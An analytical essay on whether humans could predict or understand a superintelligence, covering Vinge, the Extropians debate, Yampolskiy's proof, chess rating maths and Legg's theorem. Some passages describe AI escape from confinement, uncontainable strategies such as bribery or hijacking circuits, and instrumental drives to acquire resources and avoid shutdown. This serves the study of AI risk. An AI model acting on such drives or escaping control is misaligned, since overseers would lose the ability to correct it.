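# Whether Humans Can Model a Far More Intelligent Mind, and What the Comparison with Ants and Dogs Shows

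## What it means to model a mind, and how the dispute began

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. People who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much humans could know of such a mind. One camp relies on the animal comparison, the claim that humans would be to a superintelligence as ants, dogs or chimpanzees are to humans. A dog can live with an accountant for years and never learn what accountancy is, and on this view humans would be in the dog's place. The other camp replies that humans have language, abstract thought and now computers, and with these can understand any mind in as much detail as they have patience for. The dispute took its current form in the 1990s, in an essay by a mathematician and science fiction writer and in the arguments that followed on an email list.

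The definition concerns only ability, as does the shorter one that the philosopher David Chalmers uses in *The Singularity*, "intelligence of far greater than human levels". Neither settles whether humans could understand such a mind. They are right to leave that open, because some participants in the dispute tried to win it by including their answer in the definition.

### Five senses of "modelling a mind"

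"Can humans model a superintelligence?" has no single answer, because "modelling a mind" can mean any of five things:

- predicting its actions, which means saying in advance what the agent will do;
- predicting the outcomes it brings about, which means saying in advance what result the agent will reach, without knowing the steps;
- knowing its general nature: what kind of mind it is, what it wants, and roughly what it can and cannot do;
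- following its reasons, either by studying what it did or by hearing an explanation;
- simulating it step by step, which means going through the same operations in the same order and so arriving at the same results.

A person can succeed at outcome prediction and fail at action prediction. For example, someone who learned the rules of chess last month and is watching a master play an ordinary club member will usually guess the master's next move wrong, because the position may allow thirty legal moves and the master picks one for reasons the novice has not seen. But the novice can say at once who will win, and will probably be right.

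The novice also knows a fair amount about what the master's mind is like in general. The master wants checkmate, looks several moves ahead, remembers thousands of positions and will not give up a queen for nothing. After the game, the master may explain that a strange-looking knight move guarded a square that mattered ten moves later, and the novice may understand the whole explanation but know that he would never have found the move himself. Some of the master's other choices rest on a feel for the position that the master cannot put into words. Nobody, including the master, can simulate the master's thinking by rerunning it.

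If a chess program takes the master's place, a novice could in principle simulate it. With the program's instructions, a pencil and an enormous amount of time, he could carry out each operation by hand and arrive at exactly the moves the program makes, though he might not understand any of them. Because perfect simulation is possible without any grasp of the reasons for the moves, the five senses of modeling a mind do not form a hierarchy in which each higher sense includes the lower ones.

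The chess case shows only that someone can model a mind in one sense but not in another. It does not show that humans could predict what a superintelligence would bring about. The novice knows what counts as winning and that both players must follow the rules, and has heard that masters beat club players. Someone facing a superintelligence might have no comparable knowledge.

### Vinge's essay of 1993

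Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote novels, had been speaking about a coming "singularity" since the 1980s. He wrote up the idea for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, an interface that binds person and machine very closely, and biological improvement of the human brain.

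Vinge started from a definition that the statistician I. J. Good gave in the 1960s. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of this runaway process but had passed over its most disturbing consequences.

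Vinge's phrase "opaque wall", which later readers remembered, comes from a passage about writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. He reported that more and more of them felt such a wall across the future. They could once set unimaginable developments millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. Vinge, who extrapolated for a living, was describing how the work felt, and he offered no proof that nobody could see past the wall.

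Vinge used animals throughout the essay to make several separate points. One was about speed. Animals adapt little faster than natural selection can test them against the world, whereas humans run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. He also argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Neither point is about whether humans could understand such a machine, since a mind could think faster than humans and refuse their orders while remaining perfectly intelligible to them.

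Vinge raised the question of understanding by distinguishing two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like a human one that runs very fast. Vinge thought that even this would be hard to confine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. "Strong superhumanity" would be better in kind. To illustrate it, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enough to live through a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at a single human insight. He meant readers to answer no, and to infer that a human mind at any speed might likewise fall short of a mind above it.

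The animal comparison depends mostly on that inference, which Vinge left as a question. Although he made the word "unknowable" famous, from the beginning he did not treat the matter as closed to thought. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he speculated anyway, suggesting for instance that such a mind would probably consist of many parts, some of them about as capable as a person.

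### The argument on the Extropians list

In July 1998 the question came up on the Extropians list, an email list for people who hoped that technology would carry humans past their biological limits. In a post of 16 July, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) quoted Eugene Leitl as not seeing how "anyone who goes on two legs" could sensibly speculate about a superintelligence. Four days later Dan Clemmensen (1998) argued that humans might be unable to comprehend a superintelligence's motivations, much less predict them, because it would control its own motivations and only the laws of physics would limit what it did. Complete ignorance was hard to maintain consistently. Clemmensen himself wrote that such a mind was not even likely to keep the motives it inherited, then conceded, with a smiley, that by his own rules he could assign no probability either way.

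Leitl (1998) defended the animal comparison on 22 July by extending the scale downwards. Insects perceive vastly more than viroids, which are bare loops of RNA that infect plants, so he found it presumptuous to suppose that no similar step lies above the "bipedal ape". This is a reasonable argument that smarter minds are possible. But Leitl also wrote that if he could understand a superintelligence to any meaningful extent, it would not be one, or he would be its peer. That makes incomprehensibility part of the definition of superintelligence. The two camps disagree about whether a mind that beats humans at nearly everything would also baffle them, and a definition cannot settle that question.

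The other participants who matter most for the later debate lined up as follows.

- Hanson (1998), in *Incomprehensible Minds*, held that the existing sciences of mind already let people describe a whole zoo of possible minds; he expected foresight to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities".
- Damien Sullivan (1998) held that a superintelligence would be bigger and faster than a human but still understandable, since people can in principle carry out any computation until they run out of memory.
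- Hal Finney, a programmer, stood between the camps: humans might be as ants to such a mind, he granted, but even ants predict the few human actions that concern them.
- The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who joined in September, thought that people could foresee a good deal about a superintelligence from the goals its makers gave it.

Sullivan also distinguished failing to predict the future from failing to imagine any possibilities for it. People in 1798 could not predict how 1898 would turn out, but no one calls 1898 incomprehensible for that reason. Science-fiction writers are regularly wrong about the future, and are in trouble only when they cannot imagine any possibilities to write about. Sullivan took Vinge's wall to be this second, more serious failure, and denied that it would happen. He argued that people could already list many possibilities and some boundary conditions, and that whatever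 happened would very likely be something that could have been explained to them. In the terms set out above, he gave up on predicting a far more intelligent mind's actions but still thought people could model its general nature and its reasons.

Hanson then tried to focus the discussion on one idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he writes that earlier conversations had ranged so widely that no one examined any one claim for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, among them the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, the philosopher Max More, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on AI risk. Vinge replied to all thirteen, and an open discussion ran on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

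The comments did not go where Vinge was used to seeing them go. In past conversations, Vinge observed, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine mind equal to a human one. This group's most frequent complaint was about his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. (More had a different doubt. He found human-level AI fairly plausible and the further step to superintelligence much more remote.)

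### What Vinge claimed

Under this pressure, Vinge reduced his position to two sentences. He wrote that the creation of superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

This claim is much weaker than "unknowable". It is comparative, so it allows that people would understand something. It is also about progress, meaning the technology and the world that superhuman minds would produce. A person might fail to understand a machine's inventions but still know quite well what the machine was for. Vinge also explained that he had borrowed "singularity" from mathematics and physics, where it marks a place at which a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated one is needed, though he did not mean that anything became infinite.

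Vinge called this the mild form of his claim and thought it "still very credible". He also kept a strong form, that superhumans really would be unknowable, but he presented it as an intuition. Hanson had argued that once a creature reaches a human level of cognition, it can understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this, and that over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

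He also sketched such a mind. In humans the self-aware part is probably a small portion of what goes on in the brain, and the same could hold for a superhuman. The part that makes the decisions might be no deeper than a person, while a vast unconscious organisation beneath it sifted information and passed up extraordinarily good hunches. Sullivan thought this described something that already existed. In a post of 13 September, one of fifteen that survive in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he remarked that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and that the human head of a large firm makes decisions based on more prior processing than any human could do.

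Vinge made his best-known comparison near the end, in reply to Michael Lorrey, who had suggested that the singularity was really a horizon, which recedes as one walks towards it. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see it that way. He preferred "singularity" because earlier technical horizons had been within reach of the human mind's natural flexibility, and he guessed that this change would "very likely" be on the order of the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. He added "or a goldfish" in brackets, with a smiley. He gave no argument for this guess, and it left a great deal open, because a chimpanzee understands far more about people than a goldfish does.

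By then Hanson had stopped contesting the word "unknowable". In a post of 7 September about the timing of the singularity, Hanson (1998) wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean it literally, and that it was hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He still found Vinge's timetable radical. Most thoughtful people, he argued, would accept that our descendants might become very hard to envision given a billion years, but Vinge expected something similar within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Nine days later, when Vinge restated his two points and said that the form of the post-human world was otherwise wide open, Hanson (1998) gave up on a focused debate with the words "O.K. Uncle". He wrote that, as far as he could now tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans.

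### Why the question bears on catastrophe

Vinge listed the physical extinction of humanity among the possible results, and he was not sure it was the worst. As Bostrom (2009) put it in *Superintelligence*, humanity owes its dominant position on Earth to its brains, so a better brain might take that position away. To judge such a danger, people need a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and under which conditions. If a superintelligence were unknowable in all five senses, nobody could build such a model, and nobody could give a reason for calm either. Bostrom warned in 1998 that people would then have no ground for trying to steer events. But a threat model does not require a mind to be knowable in all five senses. A commenter who answered DragonGod in *why do people think humans are stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had no idea whether an AI could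 think a thought that no human could ever understand, and saw no practical importance in the question, for AI risk or for anything else. It does matter in practice whether people can know what such a system would be likely to bring about. Despite his talk of walls, Vinge held that if the transition came slowly, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death".

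## Predicting what a smarter agent will do

Action prediction looks the most hopeless of the five senses of modelling a mind, and *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that it is impossible. Vinge had already run into the idea behind the proof while writing fiction. He once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, remarking that nobody else could write it either. The author has to work out what such a character would do next, and an author who can do that is already as clever as the character.

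### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims that no one can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even someone who knows its goals. He argues by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
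3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
5. The person would therefore be both as smart as the superintelligence and less smart, which is impossible. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy's proof works only if the person is supposed to predict every decision the machine makes. Someone who could predict nine decisions in ten could copy only those nine, which would not make them the machine's equal. The proof therefore rules out only complete prediction, and Yampolskiy writes that it leaves room for statistical forecasts that do better than chance.

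The step from predicting decisions to making them needs a time limit, which the proof leaves out. In a chess game, whoever knows where the machine would move can simply move there, provided the answer arrives before the clock runs out. Without a clock the argument fails: the novice who simulates a chess program with a pencil matches its decisions, centuries late, without being as good at chess in any ordinary sense. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, is careful here: whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid". With machine aid the task can be easy. If the program contains no randomness, a second copy with the same settings will produce the same moves. (For some processes, mathematicians have shown that no shortcut to such a rerun exists.)

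The definition of superintelligence also allows exceptions, because it requires superiority in *nearly* every kind of thinking. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), anyone who has learned the basic strategies plays perfectly, so a superintelligence can do no better than draw against them. Arbital therefore restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. A person might still not know which of two equally good squares the machine will take, but the choice doesn't affect the result.

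So the proof holds for an unaided person who must answer as fast as the machine acts, in a domain where the machine is better. It is sound, but it doesn't support the animal comparison, because it holds for a gap of any size. The same steps show that no rival can predict every move the world's best chess player makes, yet nobody concludes that the gap between that player and other grandmasters is like the gap between humans and ants.

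### Partial prediction, forced moves and hindsight

Chess gives a rough idea of how much partial prediction is possible. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the moves chosen by Leela, a very strong chess program, with those amateurs had played. One strong version of Leela chose the amateur's move 40% of the time at each of three skill levels, although it was choosing the best move it could find, not predicting the amateur's. An amateur who guessed that Leela would play the move he would play himself would therefore be right about 40% of the time in positions of this kind, without any insight into Leela.

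Many such agreements show little because the position left few reasonable choices. In 2006 Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, investigated an accusation that Vladimir Kramnik had used a computer during his world championship match. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* (Regan, 2012) recounts that Kramnik's play matched a chess program on 29 of the last 32 moves of one game. But 21 of those 32 moves were forced, and in five more positions several moves tied. Of the other six, four were significant matches and two were clear mistakes, which Regan judged indistinguishable from chance.

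When a chess position leaves only one acceptable move, a competent observer can predict it, no matter who is playing. A far more intelligent agent would be just as predictable whenever it had only one acceptable option, as long as the observer was right that there were no others. Chess novices often get this wrong, thinking a move is forced when a master sees an alternative.

Forced moves also rarely decide a game. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) cites evidence that a few well-timed computer moves can have a disproportionate effect on results. Someone who predicted 90% of a stronger player's moves could easily lose because of the other 10%.

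The proof does not cover understanding after the fact, as when the novice understands the master's knight move once the master has explained it. Yampolskiy distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability and incomprehensibility.

### Cognitive uncontainability and rich domains

Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever rule out completely safe AI does not follow from the proof alone. A zookeeper cannot predict where in its cage a tiger will sleep tonight, but can be quite sure that it will sleep in the cage. Similarly, people can be sure that an agent will do no harm without knowing which option it will take, but they need to know that none of its options is harmful, which requires knowing roughly what those options are.

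An agent is cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. Yampolskiy treats the term as another name for unpredictability, but Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, defines it by the range of options an agent has within a particular domain. For example, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board to a human novice, who cannot imagine everything it might do there. The novice can still easily contain the program's options in the physical room, knowing that it will not reach out and knock over the board.

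The novice is confident because he knows the program has no arm, not because he understands its thinking. This kind of knowledge holds however large the gap in intelligence, but only as long as the machine's connections to the world stay the same and the observer is right about them.

An observer who can list an agent's options beforehand can limit how much its choice will surprise him. Yampolskiy proposes to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is the distance between what an observer believed before an event and what he believes after it. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. But suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves and the observer gives each a probability of 1/30. Any move will then surprise him by the base-2 logarithm of 30, or about 4.9 bits, whether he faces a club player or a superintelligence. In a comment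 on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), a reader noted that the same measure becomes infinite when something happens to which the observer had given no probability. An observer who faces an uncontainable agent is exposed to such events.

Domains in which this is likely go by the name "rich". Under the definition in *Rich domain*, an Arbital entry, a domain is rich relative to human intelligence to the extent that it meets two conditions:

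- the space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search it for all the best ones;
- the known workings of the domain do not let people easily rule out a given event, or the achievement of a given goal.

Chess as a set of abstract rules meets the first condition but mostly not the second, since everyone knows from the rules that no pawn will ever move backwards. The entry ranks domains roughly from poor to rich: abstract noughts and crosses, abstract chess, abstract Go, real-world noughts and crosses, the human brain, the Internet, the real world. Noughts and crosses with a physical opponent ranks above Go because a physical game takes place in a world with other things in it. The companion entry *Real is rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess that no rulebook covers, including annoying the opponent, bribing him with sweets, drugging him, and moving the pieces when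 he looks away. Yudkowsky's own example for noughts and crosses is a machine that turns its circuits into a radio, gets onto the Internet and pays a bystander to punch the human player.

*Real is rich* claims that almost all real-world problems are rich, or could be for all anyone knows. It quantifies this by saying that people should give any superintelligence whose options go beyond printing formal proofs at least a one-in-three chance of being uncontainable, but it doesn't derive that figure. The figure works as a rule of caution for engineers but would be poor evidence about what superintelligences are like.

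An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than people. Yudkowsky points out that a program might search a part of the space of strategies that humans handle badly, and so surprise them while being less competent overall. He thinks most anecdotes about programs doing surprising things fit this description. Surprising behavior alone is therefore weak evidence that a program is smarter than the people who made it.

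Strong uncontainability is a further condition, in which the agent knows facts that the observer lacks and uses them in strategies that the observer would not recognise as good even if he saw them in advance. Yudkowsky imagines showing people of the 11th century a sketch of an air conditioner. They would understand a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces, but they would not understand the sketch because they would not know the physics that makes an air conditioner work.

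It is debatable whether humans today are in that position, and *Strong uncontainability*, another Arbital entry, gives arguments on both sides. People in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, though both had the same kind of brain, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to know the true laws of the universe. But some domains do seem well understood. Chemists know the rules of chemistry and where those rules come from, so even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemical reactions. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, likewise proposed starting from the laws of physics and trying to rule out possibilities.

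Exclusions of this kind are probably the firmest knowledge anyone can have about a superintelligence, but they apply to methods more often than to outcomes. An agent that cannot make gold from lead can still buy gold, steal it, or persuade someone to accept lead instead. The air conditioner example also shows less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky stipulates that nobody runs the machine or explains it. Once someone switched it on, anyone from the 11th century could tell that the room was getting cooler and would know whether the machine had worked.

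### Vingean uncertainty

The standard example of predicting an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not predict where it would move, but they knew it would play to win, and the stronger they made it, the more confident they could be that it would win. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less sure of a smarter agent's next action but more sure of the final result.

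An observer can expect Kasparov to win a chess game without knowing which moves he will make. This seems puzzling, because the moves determine the result. Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* illustrates the puzzle with an imaginary machine. Before each of Kasparov's moves, the observer assigns a probability to every legal move, and the machine then picks its own move at random according to those probabilities. On every turn, the observer has exactly the same expectations of Kasparov and of the machine. Yet he should bet on Kasparov and against the machine, because the machine will sooner or later make a terrible move by chance.

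If Kasparov makes a move the observer thought unlikely, he has probably seen something the observer missed, whereas an unexpected move from the random machine is probably a blunder. The page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the general explanation using Stockfish 17, a current chess program. The rules of chess determine which positions lead to a win, but no human can work out all the consequences of those rules. A stronger player knows more of them, so each unexpected move gives the observer information about consequences they could not work out themselves.

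A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises* suggested a variation in which Kasparov himself supplies the odds. That machine would play extremely well, though perhaps not quite as well as Kasparov. So most of the first machine's weakness comes from the observer's ignorance of chess rather than from choosing moves at random.

Chess evidence does not support, as a general rule, the claim in *If Anyone Builds It* that an AI's exact actions become harder to predict as it gets smarter. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, strong versions of Leela matched human moves up to 46% of the time, while early versions played almost at random and matched them much less often. Up to a point, Leela became easier to predict as it improved, because good players often agree on which moves are good. Beyond that point, a weak observer may notice no change. Yudkowsky says he would guess the same move for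 Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, since in both cases he could only guess the move that looked best to him. A safer claim is that as an agent gets smarter, its moves remain mostly unknown while the result becomes more certain.

Chess players can put a number on how much surer. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, gives each player a rating based on past results. If the stronger player leads by D points, then

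expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5 and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Longer leads work out in the same way:

| Rating lead D | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score of stronger player | Points for weaker player in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.316 | 0.76 | 24 |
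| 400 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 |

An expected score includes half a point for each draw, so it is higher than the chance of winning. Regan suggests that a player with a 200-point lead might have a 60% chance of winning, a 30% chance of drawing and a 10% chance of losing. Real games fit the formula well. *Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) found that players with a 100-point lead won 70% of the games that were not drawn. The formula gives an expected score of 0.64 for that lead, which agrees with the 70% figure if about three games in ten are drawn. The same study lists some large upsets, including a win by a player rated 2018 over the former world champion Viswanathan Anand, then rated 2794. The formula never gives the stronger player an expected score of 1, however large the lead. For these two ratings, it gives the weaker player about one point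 in 88 games, so such a result should be rare but should happen.

The chess rating formula predicts results from earlier results and uses no information about the moves, so someone who did not know how the pieces move could use it. This makes it a clear example of outcome prediction. But the prediction depends heavily on a long public record of rated games, and no such record exists for a superintelligence doing something for the first time.

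The rating scale also shows how much extra time can help a predictor. Regan measured the quality of play at the 2012 world blitz championship, where players had three minutes each plus two seconds a move. Their ratings averaged 2715, but they made moves of the quality he would expect from players rated 2135. That 580-point gap implies that the same grandmasters, given hours to think, would be expected to score about 97 points in 100 games against themselves at blitz speed. A move that nobody could predict in three minutes may therefore be predictable in three hours.

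### What outcome prediction needs

Chess makes outcome prediction look easier than it is. Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) has an example from ordinary life that shows more of the conditions. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, yet he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car with a flight to catch. For this he has to know that his friend wants him to make the flight, that the friend can plan a route, and that the friend knows the city. (The friend need not be any cleverer than the passenger. A person can fail to predict someone's actions simply because he lacks a map.)

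Predicting what a smarter agent will achieve requires knowing its goal. The observer must also be able to recognise the result, which is easy in these examples. Anyone can see that a car has reached an airport, and anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate. Yudkowsky stresses that "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final positions but rules out a vast number of others, so a game can prove the prediction wrong. A goal such as making the world better is much less definite. Someone might correctly predict that a superintelligence will achieve it and still not know what to look for.

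Readers of the essay objected that there is nothing remarkable about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. One said that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everybody knows that it ends up in the hole. A commenter on the essay's 2012 reposting, *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, added that he could not predict any one toss of a fair coin but could predict that many tosses would come out near half heads. Neither the ball nor the coin is intelligent. The best reply came from another reader, who pointed out that someone who knew the odds of every bounce could calculate where the ball would end up without referring to any purpose. The random machine shows that knowing the odds of each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict the outcome of his game, because the observer also has to know that he is trying to win.

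A different reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. Anyone can predict the temperature of a room whose thermostat is set to 20°C, but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people come in. The reader concluded that predicting results without predicting actions is routine wherever something acts to bring about a set result, and that Kasparov's methods are unknown to most people but not mysterious. This is right, and it supports outcome prediction, since the method evidently works on simple devices as well as on minds that nobody understands. But if the heater is too weak for the winter, the room stays cold despite the thermostat. To predict a result, an observer needs some reason to think that the agent is strong enough to overcome the obstacles it faces. When two chess players are equally strong, D is zero, the formula gives 0.5, and knowing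 both players' goals perfectly does not help to pick the winner.

### Bostrom's argument from values

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom applied outcome prediction to the whole future. He argued that people should be able to influence what the first superintelligences value, because people will either create them or become them. Superintelligences with advanced technology will have a great ability to make the world fit their values, so those values will determine what it comes to look like. Bostrom thought there might be fairly few plausible candidates, namely the values that many influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence arrives. Each candidate defines what he called an attractor, the state of the world that contains as much as possible of what is valued. The world would probably settle into one of these states, and someone who knew which value had become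 dominant would know the outcome without knowing any of the steps. Yampolskiy quotes the argument at length in his survey of what may stay predictable.

Bostrom saw two of the difficulties. The makers might mistakenly give the machine values that nobody intended. And even if we know what the machine values, we cannot always tell what result to expect, because it may be very hard to compute what arrangement of matter would contain, say, the most pleasure. The argument also works only if the values stay fixed, which Clemmensen had doubted. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would not change its most fundamental values. The usual reason given is that an agent judges any proposed change to its values by the values it already has, and by those values the change will normally look like a loss.

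The argument works best when a single agent, or a group with shared values, has no serious rival, as Bostrom suspected would be the case. If several superintelligences of similar strength want different things, predicting which will prevail is no easier than predicting the winner between two equal chess players, although Bostrom expected economic reasoning to still reveal something about how they would behave. Even without rivals, much of the uncertainty is about what the machine's makers will value. People have some experience of predicting what other people will value, but the argument also takes for granted that engineers can put those values into a machine.

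### When the goal is unknown

Predicting that a smarter agent will get what it wants is useful only to someone who knows what it wants. An observer who doesn't know can try to infer the goal from the agent's past actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* proposes finding a compact description of what those actions have brought about, treating that as the goal, and expecting similar results in the future. Someone who had never heard of chess but watched Deep Blue for a month could notice that its games tend to end with the opponent's king under attack and unable to escape, and could predict that the next game would end the same way.

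An observer can also make predictions without knowing an agent's final goal. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Energy, materials and money are useful for many purposes, and so is continued operation, since an agent that has been switched off can do nothing more for its goal. An observer might therefore expect a capable planner to seek resources and avoid being switched off, whatever it ultimately wants. Yampolskiy takes an illustration from Arbital, in which people find a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. If it contained superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electrical power efficiently, and could conclude that an intelligence had designed the machine for *some* purpose.

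Yampolskiy goes much further, writing that instrumental goals are universal, that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them, and that they all reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. His paper gives no argument for the reduction, and "universal" is too strong. An agent whose only goal is to shut itself down has no reason to keep running, and one with a small task and a near deadline gains little from acquiring a power station. It is reasonable to expect instrumental goals in agents that plan far ahead towards goals that more resources would always further, but an observer who does not know an agent's goal may not know whether it is one of these.

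Even agents of that kind only tend to pursue instrumental goals, and may not always do so. In chess the queen is the most useful piece for nearly every plan, so a novice who predicts that a master will try to keep the queen will usually be right, but wrong when the master sacrifices it to force checkmate. A superintelligence might likewise give up resources, or let people switch it off for a while, if that served its plan better. People can also recognise only the resources they know about. To understand the cables in the alien machine, an engineer has to know about superconductors, which no one did in 1850.

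The two ways of coping with an unknown goal also conflict. If agents with very different goals all begin by gathering energy and protecting themselves, watching an agent do these things reveals very little about which goal it has. The more reliably instrumental goals predict an agent's behaviour, the longer an observer may have to wait before that behaviour shows what the resources are for.

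## Mathematical limits on predicting a more complex system

Yampolskiy's proof does not show how much smarter an agent has to be, or in what way, before people can no longer predict it. Writers who expect a superintelligence to be unknowable often cite several theorems about computation, but these do not answer the question either, because they are about the length of programs or about all programs at once, not about intelligence.

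### Kolmogorov complexity and the diagonal argument

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. The first million digits of pi look random, but a short program can compute them, so their complexity is low too. The shortest program that produces a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as one that contains the whole record. Switching to another programming language changes an object's complexity by at most a fixed amount, since a program can always include a translator.

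A theorem about complex systems does not automatically apply to intelligent ones, because complexity in this sense is different from intelligence. A record of coin tosses is complex but does nothing. A chess program that followed every line of play to the end would fit on a few pages and never make a mistake, though it would need longer than the age of the universe to choose its first move.

A predictor here is a program that reads a sequence of 0s and 1s so far and guesses the next bit. Anyone who has the predictor can write a second program that contains a copy of it, runs the copy on the sequence so far, and outputs the opposite of its guess. The predictor will be wrong every time. The second program needs only a few more lines than the predictor, so it is only slightly more complex. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

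Suppose that the predictor guesses whichever bit has been commonest so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. Its opponent starts like this:

| Sequence so far | Commonest bit | Predictor's guess | Opponent's next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | tie | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The opponent produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever, and the predictor gets every bit wrong despite the obvious pattern. An equally simple predictor, which guesses 0 first and then the opposite of the last bit, is wrong once and then always right. But this second predictor also has an opponent, which produces 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, a sequence that the most-common-bit predictor gets right from the second bit onwards.

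So every predictor fails completely on some sequence, but if a program can produce a sequence, a copy of that program will predict it.

### Legg's theorem

The opponent of a simple predictor is itself simple. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, a computer scientist who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, worked out what this means for any predictor meant to be good at everything. He made generous assumptions, giving the predictor unlimited time, memory and data, and counting a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stopped making mistakes, however many it had made before.

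He proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. To see why, suppose that a 500-bit predictor could learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000 bits. Its opponent might need 20 bits more than the predictor, so the opponent's sequence has a complexity of at most 520 bits. The predictor should therefore be able to learn this sequence, yet it gets every bit of it wrong. (Guessing at random does not help, because the opponent can always output the bit that the predictor is less likely to guess.)

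Legg also proved that a predictor slightly more complex than n is enough. Up to a constant that does not depend on n,

n ≤ complexity of the simplest such predictor ≤ n + 2 log₂ n

For n = 1,000, the logarithmic term adds only about 20 bits. The predictor runs every program of up to n bits in parallel, discards those whose output disagrees with the sequence so far, and copies one of the rest. Some programs stop producing output, so the predictor must have the number that never stop built into it, and no general method can compute that number. Legg proved that for any consistent system of axioms, there is a level of complexity above which nobody can prove from those axioms that any particular predictor works. He put that level at around 1,000 bits.

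This is probably the closest mathematics comes to the claim that a simple mind cannot predict a complex one. But it applies only to a predictor that must handle *every* sequence up to a given complexity. A very simple predictor can do well on one very complex sequence. For example, a sequence of a million random bits followed by endless zeros has a complexity of about a million bits, yet a predictor that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the millionth bit. Similarly, a railway has thousands of employees and moving parts, but a timetable of a few pages is enough to predict when most of its trains will run.

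Legg's result about computing time is more relevant to superintelligence. He proved that one short, fixed predictor eventually learns every sequence for which some program reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. This limit is loose, allowing about 10³⁰ steps for the hundredth bit. The sequences that only complex predictors can learn are, as he put it, "practically impossible to compute". A superintelligence would have to reach its decisions in a reasonable time. If its decisions and everything it responds to can count as the output of one computation, Legg's short predictor would eventually learn to predict them.

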